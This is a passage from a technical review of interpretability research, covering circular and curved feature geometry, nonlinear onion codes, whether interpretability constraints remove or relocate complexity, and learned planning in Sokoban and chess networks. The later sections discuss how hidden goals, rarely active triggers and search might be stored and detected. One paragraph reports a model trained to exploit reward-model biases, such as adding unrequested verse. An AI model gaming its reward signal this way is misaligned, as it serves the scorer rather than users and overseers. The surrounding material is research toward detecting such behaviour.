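Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and scored how irreducible each result was. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and twentieth-century years formed circles, and all three ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups. The researchers found few other interpretable shapes and could not tell whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

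To test whether models used the circles, the researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then moved an activation vector's point on the circle to a different day and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. Later layers could therefore use the circle alone to determine which day the question mentioned.

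A circular representation does not show that the model finds the answer by rotating around the circle. GPT-2 also had the circles, but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from a month question into an unrelated sum, the model usually output 14 or 114, and never a month. The circle of months appeared at the answer position only several layers after the addition.

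The model does the addition on circles too, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. On a circle with period 10, 4 and 14 share a point. Someone who saw only the circle of months would have guessed the wrong algorithm, even though that circle was real and later layers used its information.

### Seven spokes

Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. This would make sense if the circle represented continuous time, though the space between the days may not mean anything. In a 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah suggested that such continuity would be a reason to treat the days as one multidimensional feature instead of several one-dimensional ones.

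Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the researchers moved the activation up to halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted time changed by about a minute at most. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

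When a prompt made the day uncertain, for example by saying that a flight left "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of into the gap between the two days. It stayed close to the line from the centre to one of them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Seven dictionary entries may therefore describe the weekdays reasonably well, provided that the description includes their arrangement. But weekdays are discrete, so this result may not apply to continuous quantities such as colour or length.

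### Counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a quantity with many more values, the number of characters in the current line of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict where line breaks will fall in text wrapped at a fixed width. To do this, it has to track the character count, compare it with the line width, and judge whether the next word will fit.

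The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A weighted sum of the activations still predicts the count well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so an accurate linear prediction does not show that the count lies along one direction. Ten dictionary entries cover the curve with overlapping ranges. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65.

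The curve affects the model's output. Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a break.

A curve has two advantages over a straight line. It can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without making the activations for large counts enormous. It also helps an attention head compare the count with the line width. If both were positions on a line, the head could only multiply them, and the result would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. If they are angles $\theta_c$ and $\theta_w$ on a circle, the head can rotate the count by a fixed amount $\delta$ and compute

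$$\cos(\theta_c + \delta - \theta_w),$$

which is largest when the count is slightly below the width.

Haiku's heads do something similar with the more complicated curve. Several heads use different offsets, because one alone would respond in much the same way to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Many heads also build the curve together. In the first layer, each contributes a nearly straight piece, and the curve appears only when the pieces are added, so inspecting one head at a time would not reveal it.

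Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra complexity that comes from breaking such shapes into dictionary entries. If each of ten entries for the count can interact with each of ten for the line width, a diagram may need up to 100 connections to describe one rotation. Counting entries or connections can therefore overstate how complicated a network is.

Simple geometric descriptions have limits too. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared another model's representation of character counts with an idealized helix. The helix had an $R^2$ of only 0.18 over counts from 20 to 300.

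### Why the shapes arise

One explanation is that extra dimensions let later layers calculate more with weighted sums. If a network stores only a number $z$, a weighted sum (plus a constant) can only rise or fall steadily with $z$. If it also stores $z^2$, a weighted sum can detect values near 0.5, because

$$-(z-0.5)^2 = -0.25 + z - z^2.$$

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) uses this argument to explain why a simple sequence may bend through several dimensions. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along such a curve in almost perfect order. The weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B also bent through a third dimension, which two-dimensional plots had not shown.

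Another explanation starts from the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. Let $C(d)$ measure this association for months $d$ apart. Because $C$ is the same in both directions around the year,

$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12} = \lambda\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},$$

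where $\lambda$ is a constant. The table of associations therefore turns a yearly wave into a multiple of itself, and the same is true of the matching sine wave. Simple word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from these associations, keep the strongest patterns of this kind. Together, the yearly cosine and sine place the months on a circle, and faster waves add ripples.

The predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year.

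A shortage of dimensions can also produce ripples. In a simulation by Gurnee and colleagues, 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours, repelled all the others and settled into a rippled curve. These explanations are compatible. If the statistics of text are enough to produce a circle, though, finding one is only weak evidence of how a network calculates. A circle could also appear in a network with no interpretability constraint.

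### Position stored as magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a more unusual representation in gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep everything they remember in one vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, they trained GRUs to memorize up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them.

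The smallest networks gave each token the same direction wherever it appeared in the sequence and used its magnitude to record its position. A decimal number gives a simplified picture. If tokens are digits and each position is ten times smaller than the one before, the sequence 2, 1, 3 becomes

$$2 + 0.1 + 0.03 = 2.13.$$

To read it back, the network identifies the largest part, subtracts it, and moves on to the next. A weighted sum can't extract the middle digit directly, because that digit cycles from 0 to 9 as the number rises. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network removes one layer at a time.

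They tested three hypotheses by trying to change the stored sequence: that each position has its own set of dimensions, that each pair of neighbouring tokens does, and that the sequence is stored as an onion representation. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence.

| Size of memory vector | Separate positions | Separate pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
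| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Linear probes and small nonlinear decoders that read every position at once both failed to recover the whole sequence from the 64-dimensional networks. Decoders that read one token at a time succeeded. The onion edits also worked on large networks that kept positions separate, so their success alone does not show that magnitude is the only code. The evidence that the small networks rely on magnitude is that the onion edits worked on them and the linear edits failed.

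A shortage of dimensions is a plausible cause of the onion representation. Separate codes for every token in every position would take almost 300 directions, while the onion needs only 30. But the onion suits a task in which the network reads its memory in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. They point out that language models also have far more features than dimensions, so the same shortage could exist there.

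### Is the linear picture wrong?

Olah replied to the work on circles that people had used "linear" for two claims. The first is that every feature is a single direction. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, so their contributions add up, and scaling a contribution changes the feature's intensity but not its meaning. He considers the second claim much more important, because most interpretability methods would still work if the first were false. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the second sense.

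The weekday circle passes this test fairly well. Researchers can change the day by adding a vector, and the distance from the centre acts as an intensity that shrinks when the day is uncertain. The character count also lies in a small linear subspace, where adding the difference between two averages changes the count. In both cases, researchers can still describe the representation as linear if they treat a group of dimensions as the unit.

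The onion representation is nonlinear because scaling a token's contribution changes the token's position instead of its intensity, although the contributions still add up. In the decimal example, dividing the first token's contribution by ten turns it into the same token in second place.

Csordás and colleagues therefore reject only the strong hypothesis that networks store every concept linearly. The weaker claim, that networks store many concepts this way, has ample support. A commenter on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* expected representations to be nonlinear unless shown otherwise, because people use networks to learn functions they could not have devised themselves. The available measurements do not support this presumption. Products of entries made up only 4.5% of the total in the correction that Claflin added to a dictionary. However, products are only one kind of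 nonlinearity, and measuring them would not necessarily detect an onion representation.

### Do constraints encourage such codes?

The most direct evidence that a model can use differences in a neuron's activation strength comes from Chen and Olah's sparse one-layer model. One neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns, after which the model predicted words such as "was" or "said", and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy", after which it predicted "acy".

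In their note for Anthropic, Chen and Olah explain how the output layer can read such a code. Suppose a neuron's activation $x$ is 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and the scores of three possible next tokens are $x$, $3x-3$ and $5x-8$.

| Activation | Token for A | Token for B | Token for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | **7** |

The highest score always belongs to the right token, and multiplying all the scores by 100 would give that token a softmax probability close to 1. A limit on the number of active neurons does not prevent this code, because it needs only one neuron. The code also fails Olah's test, since doubling an activation of 1 turns A into B.

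This evidence is very thin because it comes from one neuron in a tiny model whose performance had collapsed, with no ordinary model for comparison and no count of how many neurons behaved this way. Chen and Olah presented it as an informal note. Two results from earlier sections offer some support. Pairs of neurons encoded a multiplier nonlinearly under a locality penalty, and weight-sparse circuits depended more on exact activation strengths. Neither result shows that the constraint caused a code like the onion. The GRU experiments had no interpretability constraint, so they support the idea only by analogy, to the extent that a constraint also leaves a network with too little capacity.

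The effect of a constraint probably depends on its details. Codebooks, whose codes are either on or off, prevent a code from carrying several meanings in its magnitude, but top-k limits and weight sparsity do not. For curves, even the direction of the effect is unclear. A limit on active neurons might make a network tile a curve with neurons that each cover a narrow range, which could be easier to interpret. Sparse weights might discourage curves altogether, because rotating a curve takes more connections than copying a single coordinate.

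Researchers could test for magnitude codes by training constrained and ordinary networks to the same loss, then scaling each unit's activation within its normal range. If a unit represents one feature, its effect on the predictions should only change in strength. The model should start predicting unrelated tokens if the unit has a magnitude code. Finding more units with magnitude codes in the constrained networks would be much better evidence than one neuron that responds to both pronouns and "diplomacy".

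## When a constraint removes complexity and when it moves it

When a constraint removes complexity from one part of a network, that complexity might move to LayerNorms, activation strengths, unconstrained layers or combinations of heads. But nobody could refute the general claim that interpretability constraints always move complexity instead of removing it, because there is always somewhere else to look.

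### A version of the claim that could fail

A testable version compares a constrained network with an ordinary one of the same size and loss. The relocated share is

$$r = \frac{\text{complexity gained elsewhere}}{\text{complexity lost where the constraint applies}}.$$

If the constrained layers lose 100 features and the rest of the network gains 90, $r$ is 0.9. If all the complexity moves, $r$ is 1, and if it is all removed, $r$ is 0. The general claim is that $r$ is close to 1 for every interpretability constraint, so one well-measured case near 0 would refute it.

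"Same size" can mean the same number of weights, the same number of neurons or the same amount of computation. A network that spreads its weights over twice as many neurons is the same size by the first measure and twice as large by the second. If researchers hold only one of these equal, a constraint can seem to have removed complexity when the network has grown by another measure.

The claim is more interesting if it covers only networks that lack the capacity for all the features that would lower their loss. Language models are probably among them, since there always seem to be rarer facts and finer distinctions to learn. A toy network with more neurons than it needs could disprove the claim for networks in general, but that wouldn't tell us much about language models.

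To show that $r$ is near 0, researchers would have to put an upper bound on the effect of any undetected leftover. Bounding the average effect is not enough, because a leftover that changes the loss by 0.001 nats on average could change it by 1 nat at one token in a thousand. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) call for methods that guarantee such bounds for the fine detail the methods discard. They hope to adapt tools from statistical physics, but the paper is a research agenda and does not yet offer a working method.

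### Changes that leave the function alone

One argument that constraints move complexity rather than remove it is that some changes alter only how a network looks. Swapping two neurons along with their weights tidies the wiring diagram, but every neuron still does what it did before. The softmax denominator in SoLU changes the values that researchers inspect, but the LayerNorm that follows cancels the denominator's effect.

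This argument applies only to changes that someone could undo without adding anything, such as reordering neurons or rotating the residual stream. A network can compute $|x|$ with two neurons, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, or with 20 neurons of which 18 cancel one another out. Deleting the 18 removes real complexity without changing the function, so the argument doesn't apply to that change.

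### Information that a task requires

A constraint can't remove the complexity of memorizing arbitrary facts without reducing accuracy. Suppose a network has to give the occupation of each of a million people, there are 1,000 occupations, and names don't help predict them. Each answer takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, so the network has to store about 10 million bits. If a constraint leaves no room for them in one layer, the network must store them in another or get some people's occupations wrong.

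The same kind of counting shows that a weight-sparse network can store more than its number of nonzero weights suggests. The positions of the nonzero weights also carry information. If a fraction $p$ of the weights are nonzero, specifying the positions takes

$$\frac{-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)}{p} \approx \log_2\frac{1}{p} + 1.44$$

bits for each nonzero weight. With one weight in 1,000 nonzero, this is $9.97 + 1.44$, or about 11.4 bits. In a dense network, the positions carry no information because every connection exists.

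A network with 10 million nonzero weights out of 10 billion could hold 114 million bits in the positions of those weights. If each value takes 16 bits, the values hold another 160 million, so counting only the values would miss about two-fifths of the total. Gao and colleagues point out that widening a model with a fixed number of nonzero weights gives it more freedom in where to place them. Doubling the number of possible connections adds one bit per nonzero weight. Their wider models had smaller circuits and better predictions, but could also store more information in the positions of their nonzero weights.

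These figures are upper limits. Some choices of position are equivalent because the order of the neurons doesn't matter. In a layer of 10,000 neurons with 20 connections each, this reduces the 11.4 bits by about 0.6. Training may also leave much of the remaining capacity unused. Information in the wiring may be easier to interpret than information in the values, since it is simpler to explain why two neurons connect than why their weight is 0.37 instead of 0.41.

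### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. Suppose a layer receives 1,000 features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The readable solution uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons in total. The neuron for $x_1$ and $x_2$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is exactly their AND.

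*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents a solution in which pairs of features share neurons. Each neuron adds up a random set of the features and subtracts 1, so it fires when at least two features in its set are present. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, a later layer averages all the neurons that receive both. If only those two features are present, every one of these neurons outputs 1, so the average is 1. If features 1 and 3 are present instead, only the neurons in the average that also receive feature 3 fire. If that is one neuron out of 20, the average is 0.05 when it should be 0.

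When few features are present at a time, the number of neurons this takes grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows as the square root of the number of input features, even if those features are already in superposition. But the logarithmic factors are so large that the result describes how the number of neurons scales, not a practical reduction. Shi and colleagues put the factor at about 25 billion for a million features, even in the simpler version without superposed inputs.

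In the shared solution, every neuron is polysemantic. A constraint that allowed only one AND per neuron would require many more neurons. A network of fixed width would have to drop most of the ANDs, or neurons somewhere in it would still have to help compute several ANDs each.

Sharing neurons saves width, but Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that it cannot reduce the information in the weights below a certain limit. A network whose weights take up $B$ bits has at most $2^B$ possible settings, so it can compute at most $2^B$ different functions. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of 1,000 different ANDs, chosen from the 499,500, depending on its weights. Then

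$$B \geq \log_2(499{,}500 \times 499{,}499 \times \cdots \times 498{,}501) \approx 18{,}900.$$

This limit is the same with or without superposition. At four bits per weight, it would allow a single matrix as small as 69 by 69, although the best known constructions are larger. In general, a layer with $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features of this kind. It can represent exponentially many, so computing features takes far more neurons than representing them.

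The readable solution comes close to the same limit. It has 1,000 neurons, one for each AND, each with two incoming connections. Specifying which two of the 1,000 inputs a neuron connects to takes about 18.9 bits, so the whole list takes roughly 18,900 bits. A constraint that moved a network from the shared solution to this one would therefore remove almost no information. The network would need more neurons, but it would store the information as a list of pairs that anyone could read directly from its connections.

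The bound applies to an architecture that must handle every possible list. Shi and colleagues stress that it does not limit a network that computes one particular function. Computing all 499,500 ANDs produces about 500 times as many outputs as computing a list of 1,000, but the task takes almost no information to specify because there is nothing to choose. One network can therefore be more complex than another when measured in features but less complex when measured in bits. Nearly half of the 18,900 bits are also used only to specify which output is which, and Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their bound may overstate the limits where the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

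It is less clear whether training finds such shared solutions. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues reported a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later traced its advantage to target outputs that accidentally mixed features. Without this mixing, networks trained on squared error computed half of the functions and ignored the rest.

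Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. The network now handled all 100 functions by sharing neurons, with five to seven neurons used for each feature and 10 to 12 features handled by each neuron. The training objective can therefore determine whether a network has any superposition for a constraint to remove.

Researchers may be able to read a feature outside the constrained part of a network even if the constraint didn't move it there. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found a similar pattern of readouts in a toy network whether or not its first layer stayed frozen at random values. To show that the constraint moved a feature, researchers would have to show that later layers use the feature,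 and that they use it less in a network without the constraint.

### Readable networks at no extra loss

The best evidence against the claim that constraints always move complexity rather than remove it comes from the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, which reached the same loss whether their neurons were mostly monosemantic or mostly polysemantic. The networks had only one hidden layer, and the measure of monosemanticity counted weak responses, so there were few places where features could go undetected. The researchers could explain how the most monosemantic networks worked, including their few remaining polysemantic neurons, but not how the others did.

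Their method changed where training started rather than what it rewarded. With offsets of about −1, no neuron fires at first, so the network cannot learn until weight decay slowly brings the offsets close enough to zero for neurons to fire. The researchers switched the decay off for the second half of training, so nothing in the final objective rewarded readability. The network ended up in one of several equally good solutions. An L1 penalty produced similarly monosemantic neurons, but a strong penalty hurt performance.

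This seems to refute the claim that readability always involves a trade-off. It is weaker evidence that the constraint removes complexity, because the researchers did not measure the total complexity of the two kinds of network. The readable networks may represent the same features as the others but assign them to neurons more neatly.

The networks also had two neurons for every feature. When Jermyn and colleagues made features more common, monosemantic neurons became scarcer once about 16 features were present at a time. Hardly any remained at 128, twice the number of input dimensions. The researchers tried to reduce the computation the extra neurons required by deleting connections at random, but the loss rose so much that dense layers did better with the same amount of computation.

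Some polysemanticity has nothing to do with a shortage of neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues showed that random starting weights can favour the same neuron for two features, and that training can then strengthen the overlap. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and each has a $1/m$ chance of starting on the same neuron. In half of these cases, the two features have opposite signs, and a ReLU at the output hides the overlap. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

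$$\frac{n^2}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features, the expected number is 64 with 256 neurons and still 4 with 4,096 neurons. Separating these features would require no more neurons, because spare ones already exist. But adding width is an inefficient way to separate features, since a million features would need about 250 billion neurons to bring the expected number down to one.

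The calculation assumes that features never occur together. If they sometimes did, sharing a neuron would cause errors that training could reduce by separating the features. Accidental sharing is therefore most likely between features that rarely or never occur together, such as French and base64. Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in language models comes from accidental sharing.

### More neurons for the same weights

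*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* tested whether networks could reduce interference without using more weights. In one experiment, eight neurons had to recognize whether an input satisfied any of eight clauses, each of which required four particular variables to be true. The researchers split every neuron into two and divided its incoming connections between them, so the number of nonzero weights stayed the same. Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 88.7% when they divided the connections at random, and to 99.4% when they kept the variables of each clause together.

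The positions of the weights carry information, so the complexity could have moved into the wiring. The researchers did supply information about the task in the clause-based split, because they knew the clauses. But the random split used no such information, and it still helped. This is probably because two clauses interfere only if a neuron receives the variables of both, which happens less often when each neuron has fewer inputs. For clauses of four variables, the researchers calculate that splitting every neuron in two reduces the expected number of these collisions by a factor of about 128.

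The gains extended to image classifiers. On one set of photographs, a network with four times as many neurons matched a dense one with 1.2 times as many weights. The benefit shrank when the original network was already wide, and the researchers did not test transformers. Widening the network this way reduces interference without adding weights, but each extra neuron adds an activation to compute and store.

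### Choosing a shorter algorithm

A constraint could also remove complexity by steering training towards a simpler method. For addition modulo 59, a table of answers for all 3,481 pairs of inputs takes about 20,500 bits, while the rule "add the numbers and take the remainder" fits in a sentence and gives the same outputs. If an ordinary network memorized the table and a constraint kept it from doing so, the constrained network might learn the rule instead, with no complexity hidden elsewhere.

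None of the experiments covered so far shows a constraint causing such a switch. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues do show that training can reach very different algorithms with the same loss, so a constraint could affect which one it reaches. That algorithm might not be the best one, though. Under strong locality penalties, the grid-world agents became simpler partly by responding less to obstacles, and they failed more often. A shorter algorithm removes complexity in the relevant sense only if it performs as well as the longer one, including on inputs that training did not cover.

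Whether a constraint removes complexity or moves it depends on the task. Arithmetic and grammar have rules for a network to find, but no rule will compress a list of arbitrary facts. A constraint on a language model might therefore simplify some of what the model does and move or lose the rest.

### Sorting the constraints

The table gives the outcome that the evidence best supports for each main constraint.

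| Constraint | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU alone | Payment | Performed like an ordinary model 30–50% smaller |
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Probably relocation | Performance recovered, and unrelated weak activations grew again |
| Codebooks on attention heads | Payment | Loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74 |
| Eight active neurons per layer | Payment in width | Equal loss took layers eight times as wide |
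| Distance penalties | Payment | Loss rose on all four tasks that reported it |
| Mostly zero weights | Payment, with signs of relocation | Far more computation, and circuits relied more on exact activation strengths |
| Mixtures of experts | Unclear | Comparisons differed in total size, and nobody checked attention for extra features |
| Parity bottlenecks | Payment | Training cost 8 to 14 times as much |
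| Negative starting offsets in toy networks | Removal or neater arrangement | Equal size and loss, with more readable neurons |

Higher loss may be the most common outcome in the table partly because it is the easiest to detect. Any experiment that reports the loss can reveal an increase, but researchers can detect that complexity has moved only if they examine the parts they did not constrain. A constraint can also cause more than one outcome at once, and the labels do not show how much of each occurred.

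No language model in the table clearly shows a constraint removing complexity. The best candidate is the mild L1 penalty that Cetin and colleagues used, which left most neurons inactive with almost no loss of accuracy, so much of the original activity may have been unnecessary. But a model can have fewer active neurons without having fewer features, and nobody checked whether some of the computation had moved to the attention layers.

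### What each side can reasonably claim

Pessimists have a good argument that constraints often move complexity rather than remove it. Training rewards low loss, so a network of fixed size that shares neurons among features probably does so because sharing helps. If a constraint prevents sharing in one place, sharing somewhere else is often the easiest way to keep the benefit. Adding neurons only postpones the problem if there are always finer distinctions to learn. On this view, a constrained network that performs as well as an unconstrained one of the same size may still be sharing neurons somewhere else, and the recovery of SoLU's performance was a reason to suspect this.

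The argument depends on ordinary training using a network's capacity well, which it does not always do. Accidental sharing of neurons, equally good solutions with different numbers of readable neurons, and the gains from splitting neurons at random all suggest some slack. Pessimists can reply that these examples come from small networks, and that the slack was largest where neurons were plentiful or where researchers added more.

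Designers of interpretable models can aim to put complexity where people can read it, without having to show that the total falls. The list of 1,000 ANDs contains the same choices whether they are spread over shared weights or written plainly in the connections, but it is easy to check only when written plainly. Moving complexity to a known, readable place, such as the table of token pairs in the weight-sparse models, could be a success.

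This defence works only if the constraints cover the whole network, or at least leave no uninterpreted part with enough capacity to matter. Constraining the feedforward layers alone is not enough. Sparse weights come closer, but their drawbacks may be acceptable only for a small model built to study one dangerous behaviour, not for a general-purpose one.

Researchers could test the two views by training constrained and ordinary networks to the same loss at several widths. As width grows, pessimists should expect $r$ to stay near 1 until the networks have more neurons than useful features, a point language models may never reach. Designers should expect $r$ to fall well before then.

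## Where a learned search process would be stored

Anyone inspecting a network for hidden search needs to know whether a constraint would leave the parts of the search visible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They define a plan more loosely, as a sequence of future actions. A network could represent a plan without comparing it with any other, so finding a plan in a network is not enough to show that it searches.

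### The parts of a search and how often they are active

A search needs the current state, candidate actions, predictions of where each action leads, an evaluation, and a loop that compares the options. Some of these exist as activations and others mainly as weights. For example, the rule for how a knight moves can be stored in the weights, where it stays whether or not the network is using it. The trade-off behind superposition applies to activations and depends on how often a feature is active and how much it matters.

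The table gives what that trade-off would lead us to expect in a network that searches on most inputs.

| Part | Where it exists | How often it is active | Expected storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | Activations | Always, but each detail is less common | Own dimensions for common details, superposition for rare ones |
| Candidate actions | Activations | Often if there are few possible actions, rarely for each one if there are many | Depends on the number of actions |
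| Predicted results | Rules in weights, results in activations | The rules apply constantly, but most results are rare | Readable rules are possible, with superposed results |
| Evaluation | Activations, or implicit in the weights | Nearly always | Own dimension |
| Loop | Weights | Whenever the network runs | Possibly no feature at all |

To see why common machinery should get its own dimension, we can extend the earlier two-feature calculation. If features $i$ and $j$ occur independently with frequencies $p_i$ and $p_j$ and have importances $I_i$ and $I_j$, storing them as opposites in one dimension costs

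$$L = \frac{p_i\,p_j\,(I_i + I_j)}{6}.$$

Suppose an evaluation is active on 90% of inputs, two other features are each active on one input in 1,000, and all three have an importance of 1. The network has two dimensions for them. If the two rare features share a dimension, the loss is $0.001 \times 0.001 \times 2/6$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$. If the evaluation shares a dimension with one of the rare features, the loss is $0.9 \times 0.001 \times 2/6 = 3 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 900 times higher. The evaluation should therefore get its own dimension.

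A goal might matter only when a text mentions a particular kind of bank transfer, which happens on one input in 10,000. Ignoring the goal adds $p/3$ to the loss, or about $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$. Storing it opposite an equally rare feature adds only $p^2/3$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{-9}$, and a separate dimension would remove only that second amount. For a separate dimension to reduce the loss as much as the evaluation's dimension does, the goal would have to be about 180,000 times as important as the feature it shares a dimension with.

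Storing a trigger that never occurs in training doesn't change the training loss, so training neither rewards nor penalizes it. If a network responded to the factors of RSA-2048, as in Filan's example, it would probably do so by combining features it had learned for other reasons, so there might be no "RSA-2048" feature to find.

These examples are inconclusive, partly because a general language model may search on only a few inputs. If the evaluation were active on 1% of inputs instead of 90%, sharing its dimension would cause 90 times less interference. A feature with its own dimension can also be spread over many neurons, as in the drawing of French and chess.

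Goals, however, may be active much more often than their visible effects suggest. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as dialogues, but in only one of the same prompts without that format. The model had about a 48% chance of beginning an unrequested verse about its own poem, and suppressing this and related features cut that to 12%. The researchers found the features with a learned dictionary, which doesn't show whether the features had dimensions of their own.

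### Sokoban plans in single channels

The most complete account of planning inside a network is of one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level impossible. The network has about 1.3 million parameters and three layers, and it runs those layers three times before each move. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board.

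In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which make predictions from weighted sums of activations. A probe could predict whether a box would later leave a square, and in which direction, from the 32 activations at that square. Adding the activations at neighbouring squares barely improved its predictions. The decoded plans grew forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, and changed when a route proved blocked.

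To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues made 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 for the player and 200 for a box. They then added the probes' direction vectors to the activations to try to make the network choose the long route. This worked in 90–99% of cases for the player's route, depending on the layer, and in 56–81% for a box's route. Random vectors worked in 28–34% of cases for the player's route and 4–32% for a box's.

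On harder levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also looked for a representation of each plan's value but found none, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing the values of several plans.

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that much of the plan could be read from single channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that a box there will be pushed right. Of the 96 channels, 59 carried parts of the plan, and 21 had no clear interpretation. Clearing the 59 channels' memory of the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while clearing a random 37 of the plan channels reduced it by 41.3%.

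Editing the box channels redirected the network in 86% of cases, compared with 83% for the best earlier probe, a difference within the margin of error. For the player's own movements, editing the channels worked in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' weaker performance to channels that correlate with the plan but don't drive it.

The weights store the rules for predicting results. Some weights extend a path by copying activity from one square to the next in the channel's direction, and weaker ones let the path turn. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it. When the researchers forced the activity at walls to be positive, the network planned a route through a wall. If two routes compete, their channels suppress each other until one route remains.

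No channel, however, stores the preference for short routes. Shorter routes usually win because they are completed sooner, although the penalty of 0.1 points per step in training might lead us to expect a number that falls as a route gets longer. Suppose a path grows by one square at each end per round of computation. A six-square route joins up after three rounds and a ten-square route after five, by which time the shorter one can already have suppressed the longer one. This mechanism may explain why the earlier probe for plan values failed.

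Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly. The path activity does resemble an estimate of how promising each move is, but the preference for shorter routes exists only in the timing, which complicates the claim.

The path channels are weaker evidence than they first seem for the idea that common machinery gets its own dimensions. Although the machinery runs on every move, each channel is active at only a few squares. If planned box routes cover 16 of 64 squares and use the four directions equally, each direction is active at about 6% of squares. Competing directions also rarely stay active together, so "left" and "right" could share a channel with little interference, one as positive values and the other as negative.

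Spare capacity is the more likely reason for the separate channels. The network has 96 channels and only 16 kinds of path information to store (four directions, for boxes and the player, in the near and distant future). The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks, but we can't infer from those results what a network with less spare capacity would do.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

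Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose neural network suggests moves to a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network looks ahead on its own by studying it without the search program. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each square of the board as a token.

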